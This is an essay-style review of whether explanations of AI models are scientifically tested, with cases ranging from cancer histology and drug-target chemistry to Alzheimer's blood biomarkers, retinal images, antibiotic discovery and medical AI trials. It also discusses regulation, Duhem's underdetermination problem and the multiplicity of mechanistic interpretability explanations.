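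*Transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology* (Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues, 2023) is one of the largest studies, covering more than 13,000 patients in 16 groups. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026), its network detected 99% of the tumours with microsatellite instability, and 99% of the patients it classified as negative did not have the instability. The second figure is less impressive because only about one patient in ten has the instability, so a network that classified every patient as negative would be right about 90% of the time.

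Laboratories can check these predictions with a different kind of measurement. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* (2023) used 2,190 patients from the United Kingdom and 2,448 from Germany. Laboratories had tested the British patients' tumours by staining them for the proteins that repair DNA, and the German patients' tumours by examining the DNA itself. Both methods label the tumour reliably, but the label doesn't show which parts of the slide a network used or why they matter.

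Wagner and colleagues' network produces eight heatmaps for each slide, which Boge and Mosig compare with the accepted account of the disease. In that account, faulty DNA repair leaves errors in many genes, some of the altered genes produce proteins that the immune system treats as foreign, and immune cells then enter the tumour in a distinctive pattern. The heatmaps highlighted the kinds of tissue a pathologist would expect from this account, including the mucinous regions. This match did not confirm a use-novel prediction, and with eight maps it was easier to find something familiar in at least one.

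If a map had regularly highlighted something outside this account, such as an unusual kind of blood vessel at the edge of the tumour, researchers could have stained new tumours for that vessel and counted how often it occurred in those with and without the instability.

The predictions are useful to a hospital without any of this. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the instability, a model with the pooled accuracy would flag 90 of them and 126 of the others. The hospital could send only these 216 patients for a molecular test, but would miss ten cases.

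### Caffeine and two drug targets

Most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, called the drug's target. For diseases such as Parkinson's, chemists sometimes prefer one compound that acts on two targets, and they want to know which part of a molecule makes this possible. Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021), in *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*, used Shapley values to look for such parts.

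Their two targets were monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the brain, and the adenosine A2A receptor, a protein that passes signals into cells. In a public database, they found 52 compounds recorded as active against both targets and 5,498 recorded as active against only one. They described each compound by the small groups of neighbouring atoms it contained, and trained a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees, to separate the dual-target compounds from the single-target ones.

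On compounds held back from training, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on single-target and dual-target compounds) was 95%. But single-target compounds were so much more common that most of the compounds it labelled dual-target were single-target according to the database. In one trial, it recognised 23 of 26 dual-target compounds but also labelled 85 single-target compounds as dual-target.

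For each dual-target compound that the model classified correctly, Feldmann and colleagues selected the five groups of atoms with the highest Shapley values. They coloured the ten most frequently selected groups on drawings of the molecules. In some drawings, the coloured atoms together made up caffeine, which was one part of a larger compound.

| | Recorded as active against both targets | Recorded as active against one target | Share recorded as active against both |
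|---|---|---|---|
| Contains caffeine | 27 | 135 | 16.7% |
| Does not contain caffeine | 25 | 5,363 | 0.5% |

The evidence that the model responds to caffeine is good. If it does, it should also mislabel single-target compounds that contain caffeine as dual-target, and it did so for nearly all of the 135. Feldmann and colleagues had identified caffeine by looking only at dual-target compounds that the model classified correctly, so they had not used these mistakes to form the explanation. The model must also use other features, because labeling every compound that contains caffeine as dual-target would give a balanced accuracy of only about 75%.

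Boge and Mosig also consider a claim about the molecules themselves, that caffeine causes a compound to act on both targets. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature, without doing a new experiment, and found that chemists had already reported caffeine derivatives that act on both targets. Boge and Mosig add that these molecules were clearly different from those in the database sample. They conclude that the only reasonable explanation left is a real connection between caffeine and dual-target activity.

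The chemists' results support a connection, but they also show that containing caffeine is not enough to make a compound bind tightly to both targets. In *Dual inhibition of monoamine oxidase B and antagonism of the adenosine A2A receptor*, Pretorius and colleagues (2008) attached different side chains to the same position on caffeine. Some compounds with a long phenylbutadienyl side chain bound tightly to both targets, but those with a shorter phenyl or benzyl side chain had a relatively weak effect on the enzyme.

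The agreement between the model and the literature is also less independent than it seems. *Dual-Target-Directed Drugs that Block Monoamine Oxidase B and Adenosine A(2A) Receptors* (2009) reviewed efforts to develop drugs for these two targets, starting from caffeine. Chemists were making caffeine derivatives and testing them on both targets twelve years before Feldmann and colleagues published their analysis, so caffeine may be common among the recorded dual-target compounds partly because chemists chose to work on it.

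The same may be true of another structure that the Shapley values highlighted. In some dual-target compounds without caffeine, the coloured atoms outlined a ring found in benzothiazinones. *Dual targeting of adenosine A(2A) receptors and monoamine oxidase B* (2013) describes benzothiazinones that chemists had developed for the same pair of targets. A model trained on published compounds can learn which families of compounds chemists have explored, so an explanation of the model may reflect their choices as well as the chemistry.

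Gaps in the database make this hard to sort out. Feldmann and colleagues suspect that many of the 135 single-target compounds with caffeine look like exceptions only because nobody tested them on the second target. They found measurements for 17, which showed activity too weak to meet the study's threshold. Testing the other 118 on the second target, along with a similar number of compounds without caffeine, would be a simple experiment whose result nobody could have looked up in the database.

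To test the causal claim more directly, Boge and Mosig propose altering the caffeine part of a dual-target compound and checking whether the compound still acts on both targets. If that is too difficult, they suggest comparing a large and varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a varied group that do not. Feldmann and colleagues' sample already gives a hint of what the first experiment might show. In one dual-target compound, a carbon atom replaces one of caffeine's nitrogen atoms, so exact caffeine is not necessary for acting on both targets.

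In their earlier paper, Boge and Mosig point out that a counterfactual explanation is in theory a testable claim about the real object, since someone could alter the object and check whether its true class changes. Chemists can often do this by making the edited molecule, whereas nobody can alter a patient's tissue to match an edited picture. Lamens and Bajorath (2023), in *Explaining Multiclass Compound Activity Predictions Using Counterfactuals and Shapley Values*, identified small changes to compounds that would change a model's prediction about their targets. They made these changes on a computer, but a laboratory could make some of the same pairs of original and altered molecules and measure their activity.

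It is also unclear whether dual-target activity has a signature of its own. When Feldmann and colleagues applied the model to a different pair of targets, monoamine oxidase B and acetylcholinesterase, it did no better than guessing. A new model trained on that pair relied heavily on another structure, coumarin, present in 32 of the 70 dual-target compounds. The literature again contained matching examples. In *Explaining Accurate Predictions of Multitarget Compounds with Machine Learning Models* (2023), Lamens and Bajorath unexpectedly found that models built for individual targets can also recognise compounds that act on several. A dual-target compound may simply have the features each target requires.

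The predictions alone would not have identified caffeine, so the Shapley values added some information. But more than half of the 52 dual-target compounds contain caffeine, and counting common structures would probably have revealed it without a model. Chemists also already knew about it. The study is better evidence that the method can recover a known chemical pattern than that it can find a new one.

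### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In a more recent case, the explanation did not match what researchers expected from the literature. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. These pieces carry chemical tags called methyl groups, which help control which genes are active. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to changes in this tagging, known as methylation.

The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA sequences and their methyl groups. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) reports high accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from blood. The company trained its Alzheimer's classifier on DNA from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

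*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, worked with Prima Mente to explain the classifier. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite Pleiades' internal values as a list of separate features, then calculated how sensitive the classifier's output was to each one. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. Researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer, but nobody had studied it systematically in Alzheimer's.

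To test whether fragment length is associated with the disease, Goodfire's team built a much simpler classifier that did not use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training group. They tested a weighted sum of these 11 on 25 people from a separate study. For comparison, they put two kinds of feature from the earlier literature through the same process.

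| Features in the simple classifier | AUROC on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types that the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

This comparison is valuable because it tests the idea that came from the model against ideas from the literature. Fragment length scored highest, but with only 25 people, the intervals are too wide to show which idea is best. The true score for fragment length could be anywhere from near chance to near perfect.

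A feature can be important to a model merely because it removes noise from another feature, as with blood pressure and age. If fragment length mattered only in that way, a classifier that used fragment length alone should not have predicted the disease. The interval of 0.56 to 0.95 lies above 0.5, which is some evidence that fragment length is directly associated with the disease.

Even if fragment length is directly associated with Alzheimer's, it may reflect some other difference between patients and healthy people rather than the disease itself, as Goodfire acknowledges. The 25 people differed from the training group in age, in how doctors had diagnosed them, and perhaps in how laboratories had handled their blood, so a quirk of the training group's samples is unlikely to explain the result. A difference between patients and healthy people that was common to both studies, such as medication,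 could still explain it.

The simple classifier did not work on people with Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's. The result is evidence against the classifier detecting brain damage in general, but a classifier that fitted only the Oxford samples would also have failed on the Parkinson's data.

On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Its research post describes the same work as an early proof of concept, which fits the evidence much better. When Prima Mente and Goodfire published the result, they were checking it in larger groups.

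The explanation contributed more here than in the caffeine study. Pleiades could have kept classifying blood samples without anyone learning that fragment length mattered. A researcher who knew the cancer work might have thought to test fragment length in Alzheimer's, but there were many other signals to try. Goodfire calls this contribution "hypothesis triage", meaning that the explanation helped researchers decide which idea to test first.

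### Differences between men's and women's eyes

Ophthalmologists cannot normally tell a man's retina from a woman's. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), clinicians trained a model to do this, using 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye. The model had an AUROC of 0.93 on similar photographs and correctly classified 79% of 252 photographs from a hospital. Its success shows that the photographs contain some difference between the sexes, but not what the difference is.

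In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of the retina. They used images from explanation methods to form 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. They tested all 14 on a separate set of photographs and found a significant difference for nine. They then tested those nine on another new set and confirmed five.

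In male eyes, the network of blood vessels was longer, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of the upper retina on the temple side. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker. Chance probably doesn't explain these results, because if none of the nine remaining differences had been real, we would expect fewer than one to pass a final test at the usual 5% threshold.

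The tests used measurements of the eye, not the network's output, so they tested claims about eyes rather than about the network. The photographs were new, but they were the same kind of evidence that had suggested the hypotheses. Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists guessed patients' sex no better than chance, and afterwards they did significantly better. Predictions alone could not have taught them this, because a list of correct labels does not describe the differences to look for.

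The confirmed differences may account for only part of what networks detect. An average difference between men and women can be real but too small to classify most individuals correctly. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind such predictions as elusive, even with heatmaps. None of the five confirmed differences concerns the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision. Yet the 2021 model was correct for about 85% of healthy eyes and 69% of eyes with disease of the fovea. This suggests that the fovea matters to that model, though disease might make a photograph harder to classify for other reasons.

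Men and women in a collection of photographs may also differ in age or health, which could affect their blood vessels. The same group controlled for such differences more carefully in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), where they investigated whether eye damage from diabetes looks different in men and women. They selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women matched in age, ethnicity and severity of the disease. Except in pregnancy, doctors do not currently consider a patient's sex when they diagnose or treat this condition, so a confirmed difference could be useful in practice.

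### A new class of antibiotics

The strongest test so far comes from chemistry, where researchers can test a hypothesis about a molecule directly in a laboratory. Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues did this in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024).

They first tested whether each of 39,312 compounds harmed human cells and whether it stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin and blood infections. They trained networks on the results and used the networks to predict the effects of about 12 million other compounds. For compounds that the networks predicted would be effective and safe, they looked for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that was enough for the networks to predict antibiotic activity. A search algorithm finds a rationale by removing atoms while checking that the predicted activity of the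 remaining part stays high.

A rationale by itself is a fact about the networks, but it suggests the chemical hypothesis that compounds sharing the part it identifies form a class of antibiotics. Wong and colleagues obtained 283 compounds and tested them on bacteria. Active compounds were more common in the classes the rationales had suggested. Compounds from one class worked against strains that resist the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice.

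Further experiments addressed how the compounds work. Wong told the Broad Institute, in *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, that there was "pretty strong evidence" that they disrupt the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the bacterial membrane that the cell uses for energy. The rationale had shown which part of the molecule to look at but contained no information about membranes. The team passed its findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit that Collins helped start, for more detailed study of the compounds and their possible medical use.

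Models can also find antibiotics without any explanation. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* (2026) describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a network on only 2,335 compounds and their effect on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The network's predictions led them to halicin, an antibiotic that works in a new way and is structurally unlike the known ones. Wong and colleagues would probably also have found some active compounds if they had ignored the rationales and tested the compounds with the highest predicted activity.

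The rationales added a way to move from single compounds to a class. A chemist who has one active molecule does not know which parts are essential. A rationale suggests which parts the chemist should keep when trying to make the molecule safer or more effective.

An explanation that attributes a molecule's activity to one part of it, called the rationale, can be wrong even when the molecule kills bacteria, so it needs its own test. Chemists can make one set of variants that keep the rationale and change the rest of the molecule, and another set that change the rationale and keep the rest. If the rationale is responsible for the activity, most of the first set should still kill bacteria and most of the second should not. If the chemists record the network's predictions for both sets beforehand, they can check whether they learned anything from the rationale beyond what they knew from the predictions.

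## Does a medical AI need a tested explanation if it has passed a clinical trial?

Chemists want to know which part of a molecule kills bacteria so they can try to improve it. A hospital that buys software for reading mammograms mainly wants to know whether patients do better with it. A randomised trial can measure this directly by assigning patients to care with or without the software. Some writers therefore argue that a model with good results needs no explanation.

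### The case for relying on results

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that doctors are justified in believing a model's output if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, an oncologist who uses a program to calculate chemotherapy doses needs evidence that the doses are usually right, but doesn't need to know how the program reached them. The evidence can include comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results hold up when conditions vary, the program's record in earlier use, and expert judgement.

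Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the problem of trust to another program. Someone who distrusts a black box may have no better reason to trust the program that draws a heatmap to explain it.

This is a good objection to untested heatmaps. It is weaker against an explanation that has correctly predicted a model's output on new inputs, because people can check a prediction without knowing how the explanation method works. Durán and Jongsma are also closer to their opponents than their main claim suggests. They first say computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a model is reliable.

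Ghassemi, Oakden‐Rayner and Beam, writing in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to create justified trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They call the expectation that these methods will do so "a false hope". They recommend rigorous validation, including on data from outside the setting where the model was developed, and advise against requiring explainability. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, use "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that an explanation produced after the fact has made a black box clearer.

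The misleading attention maps in Kaczmarzyk and colleagues' blue-square experiment show that this can happen. But in the same experiment, the researchers could still make a useful general claim about the model by deleting the tumour. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument does not rule out claims of this kind.

Rudin also distrusts explanations of black boxes, but concludes that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that agreed with a model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. She prefers models that people can read. She gives three short rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS does.

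Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on readable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. When the inputs are a few meaningful facts, such as age and blood pressure, developers should at least try a readable model first. A short list of rules is much less likely to work on the millions of pixels in a mammogram, so Rudin's advice does not remove the need to decide what evidence to require for a black box.

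### What the trials have found

Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023, of which 70 (81%) had a favourable main result. The median trial had only 359 patients, and 63% took place at a single centre. More than half measured diagnostic performance, such as how many growths a doctor detected, rather than what happened to patients afterwards. Han and colleagues think trials with disappointing results probably went unpublished. In *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, a separate review, only 11 of 19 trials had a positive main result.

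The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening is far larger, with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

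The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes figures for cancers found at screening, from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
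| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial succeeded because the upper end of that range, an 18% increase, is below the 20% limit. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The subtitle of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the counts (82 with AI and 93 without), but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

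The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, and most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the higher detection rate alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have made anyone ill, but most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The European panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. The software also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

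All of this is good evidence for using the software in Swedish screening, and none of it required an explanation. The software also marks suspicious areas for radiologists to interpret. The trial cannot show how much the marks helped, because screening in the AI group used both the marks and the risk scores. But ordinary care already tests part of what the marks suggest, because when doctors biopsy a marked area, they find out whether the tissue they sampled contains cancer.

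In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a network that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. For patients in the intervention group, the doctors received the network's report, and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, although the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.70 to 0.99) includes effects close to zero.

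Lin and colleagues write that they have not fully established how the alert reduced deaths. High-risk patients in the intervention group received more intensive care, which could plausibly explain the reduction. If so, the alert might prevent few deaths in a hospital with no spare intensive care beds, however accurate the network is. A heatmap of the electrocardiogram would not supply the missing explanation, because that explanation concerns what doctors did in response to the warning.

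The researchers also found that the network's score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and a standard early warning score for patients whose condition is getting worse. As with ProPublica's formula for COMPAS, these correlations do not show what the network responds to.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a different alert, for hearts that pump too little blood, and found no significant difference in deaths (4.3% with the alert, 4.5% without). This does not contradict Lin and colleagues' result, because the two alerts had different purposes, but it does mean that success with one electrocardiogram model is weak evidence that another will succeed.

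### Lemons, lithium and a new hospital

Boge and Mosig agree that trials come first, because there is no point in explaining a treatment that does not work. They respond to the reliability argument by saying that people who start using a treatment will have questions that a trial may not answer. Their main example is scurvy, a disease that killed sailors on long voyages.

In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that citrus fruit cured scurvy. According to Boge and Mosig, the British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons in 1797, but unexplained failures continued for more than a century. People boiled the juice to preserve it or stored it in copper, and the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. No one could explain why guinea pigs developed scurvy when most animals did not, either.

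Researchers identified vitamin C in the 1930s, which answered all these questions. Heat and copper destroy the vitamin, the limes contained less of it, and most animals make their own. The explanation also improved the treatment, because it led to cheap synthetic vitamin C.

A hospital that installs a model from elsewhere may have a different scanner, different patients or a different way of preparing tissue, and the original trial does not show which of these differences matter. Boge and Mosig argue that without an explanation, researchers typically cannot work out which changes to test. For example, someone who knows that a model responds to the markers on an X-ray knows to check the markers at the new hospital.

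The analogy has limits. Lind gave citrus fruit to only two of 12 sick sailors, so his evidence was far weaker than MASAI's. The navy could also have discovered that limes were inferior by comparing them with lemons in another trial, without knowing about vitamin C. Scurvy therefore shows that trial results may not hold when conditions change, and that people can use an explanation to identify which changes are dangerous, but not that an explanation is the only way to find out.

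Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability can vary from place to place. They mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A reliabilist would naturally respond by measuring reliability again at each hospital. Ahn, Jang and colleagues, in *Prognostic Value of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiography for All-Cause Mortality*, reach the same conclusion about models like Lin and colleagues'. Across the studies they combined, the AUROC for predicting death was 0.843 overall but 0.758 in external validation.

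Measuring again can be slow when the outcome is rare. Suppose a hospital screens 20,000 women with the software. At MASAI's rate, it should expect 31 interval cancers, but chance could easily produce any number from about 20 to 42. The hospital would have to wait two years for the count, and even then it might not notice if the software had missed enough cancers to raise the expected number by a third. If it had a tested explanation of which feature the software responds to, it could check within days whether its own scanner changed that feature.

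The explanation would still need checking at the new hospital. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. The researchers compared how reliable the explanations were for two groups of surgeons, who operated on prostates of different sizes. The explanations were more reliable for one group at the hospital where the system was trained, equally reliable for both at a second hospital, and more reliable for the other group at a third.

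Randomised trials support the use of lithium for bipolar disorder, but nobody knows how it works. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but it is unclear whether each one produces the benefit or only side effects. Boge and Mosig contrast lithium with vitamin C to show how an explanation can lead to better treatment. But doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without an explanation, so the lack of one is not by itself a reason to withhold a treatment that works.

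This is reasonable for lithium because it is the same substance in every pharmacy, and because doctors measure its level in patients' blood, since too much is poisonous. A model's input, however, changes with the scanner. A hospital that wants to treat a model like lithium should therefore keep its equipment and procedures close to those in the trial, and keep measuring the model's performance. If it cannot do both, its situation is more like the navy's, and it has more reason to want a tested explanation.

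### Do explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model?

An explanation could also be useful at the bedside if it helped a doctor recognise when a model was wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

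Some predictions came from an ordinary model, and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the ordinary model's predictions and explanations than with no help. It was 11.3 points lower with the biased predictions, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the clinicians had the information they needed. Ribeiro and colleagues' students did much better at spotting that a classifier relied on snow, but they were asked to judge the classifier, and snow is easy to recognise. The clinicians were asked to diagnose a patient, and had to work out for themselves what a highlighted area meant.

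A plain statement that the model's answer changes with bone density might have worked better. It would also be more useful to the people deciding whether a hospital should buy the model, who could then reject it before it affected any patient. The study tested neither possibility, and it used written cases instead of real patients.

Newer research has not settled the question. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people more willing to follow the advice will raise their accuracy, even a false explanation.

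Ratings of trust have the same weakness. Ud Din and colleagues describe a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for trust and clarity. They also describe an experiment in which 118 people who were not medical experts trusted counterfactual images more than maps from LIME or relevance propagation. Greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* concludes that explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

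Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that human oversight of medical AI often becomes a quick approval because clinicians are short of time and inclined to accept a computer's answer. A clinician who is rushed and trusting is unlikely to study a heatmap closely enough to find a fault that the developers missed.

### What the law requires

As of late 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule requiring medical AI to come with a tested explanation. Both rely mainly on evidence that a device is safe and works as its manufacturer claims, which is close to the position of Durán and Jongsma.

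The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this right requires an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied. An invented reason would therefore not be enough, but the court did not say how to test whether an account is true. The right would not normally cover a mammogram that a radiologist also reads.

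The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. It requires manufacturers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. This duty does not yet apply to AI in medical devices, and it does not prescribe a test of whether an interpretation is correct.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that analyses medical images or electrocardiograms as a medical device. Some other software that advises clinicians is exempt if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption gives developers a reason to supply explanations, but it also means that the FDA does not check before sale whether the stated basis is the real one.

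Device law can still require evidence about a heatmap. A manufacturer that advertises that its heatmap locates tumours has to support that claim like any other claim about the device's performance. It could compare the heatmap with radiologists' outlines or biopsies, without testing whether the model's answer depends on the tumour.

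## When an explanation passes or fails a test, what has been shown?

If a manufacturer's heatmap doesn't match biopsies, the explanation may still be true. An explanation alone never implies what a biopsy or a stain will show. The prediction also depends on assumptions about the software and the laboratory, and one of those may be wrong instead. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics in 1906.

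### What a failed test could mean

Suppose we explain a tissue classifier by saying that it responds to tumour, and we predict that a stain will show tumour where the heatmap is hot. The prediction also depends on four other assumptions. The heatmap must accurately mark what the classifier responds to, and the software must have aligned the stained image with the original scan. The pathologist must have outlined the tumour correctly on the stained image, and the cut-off for counting a pixel as hot must be sensible.

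If the Dice score is only 0.2, at least one of these five claims is probably false. Further experiments can help identify which.

| Possible fault | Further experiment | Result that would point to this fault |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier doesn't respond to tumour | Delete the outlined tumour from the scan and rerun the classifier | The cancer score barely falls |
| The heatmap is inaccurate | Delete the hot areas and rerun the classifier | The cancer score barely falls |
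| The images are misaligned | Realign them by blood vessels visible in both, without looking at the heatmap | The overlap rises sharply |
| The outline is wrong | Cut out the hot areas that lie outside the outline and sequence their DNA | They contain tumour mutations |
| The cut-off is unsuitable | Choose a cut-off on other slides and apply it to this one | The overlap rises sharply |

Each experiment has its own assumptions. Deleting the tumour depends on the outline being correct, though not on the heatmap. Deleting the hot areas could leave the score high because the classifier can still detect a second tumour elsewhere on the slide, so the researcher should use slides with only one tumour.

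A model's design can also rule out one possible reason for a failed test. CompSegNet calculates its label from its map, so there is no need to assume that the map reflects what the label depends on. Schuhmacher and colleagues instead blamed part of the low overlap between map and outline on the pathologist having drawn the outlines from plastic slides. They could test this by staining a neighbouring slice on glass and checking whether the pathologist's outline shrinks towards the area the network marked. Without such a check, blaming the outlines is only a way to keep the explanation despite an unwelcome result.

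A failed test counts more against an explanation when the other assumptions are more reliable. Suppose the explanation has a 0.5 probability of being true before the test. If it is true and all four assumptions hold, it fails the stain test 5% of the time; otherwise it fails 90% of the time. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of holding, a failure lowers the explanation's probability to 0.28. If each has a 99% chance, the same failure lowers it to 0.08. Checking the alignment and the outlines before the test therefore makes a failure much more informative.

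### Many explanations can pass the same test

A successful prediction does not single out one explanation, because others may predict the same result. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many mechanistic explanations can fit a single network. A mechanistic explanation states what algorithm a network carries out and which of its neurons carry out each step.

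They used networks small enough for a computer to search thoroughly. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Starting from circuits:** They looked for parts of the network that gave the right answers on their own, then for ways to read each neuron in such a part as a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1".
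- **Starting from algorithms:** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched their steps. To count as a match, a neuron's value had to have the predicted effect on the output when they copied it from one run into another.

The first search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had about 536 readings on average, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations. The second search found 159 perfect matches, with some for each of the two algorithms.

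Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. In an example that Méloux and colleagues list in full, one algorithm computes "at least one input is 1, but not both" and another computes "not both and not neither". The two algorithms use the same two neurons but swap the meanings of high and low values, so they are arguably one mechanism described in two ways. Other explanations in the list place the same step in different neurons, which is a real disagreement about where the computation happens.

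These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

### Separating explanations that have passed

A better test can sometimes distinguish between the remaining explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same French research unit, gives a simple example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Someone could explain the output by A alone, by B alone, or by both.

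A common test sets every neuron outside the proposed explanation to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. All three explanations pass, because either neuron alone is enough to preserve the output. A second test keeps the input at 0 and forces one neuron to 1.

| | Output when A is forced to 1 | Output when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if only B matters | 0 | 1 |
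| Predicted if both matter | 1 | 1 |
| Actual output | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both neurons passes. But in a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations. In that case, the paper recommends that they report every explanation that still fits, not just the one their software happened to find.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may be harmless if each one helps people predict or control the network. Whether it is harmless depends on what people want to do. Any of the three explanations above works for predicting the output. But if someone relies on the explanation that "only A matters" and switches off A to stop the network from giving a harmful answer, B will still produce that answer.

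### Comparing the result with an untrained network

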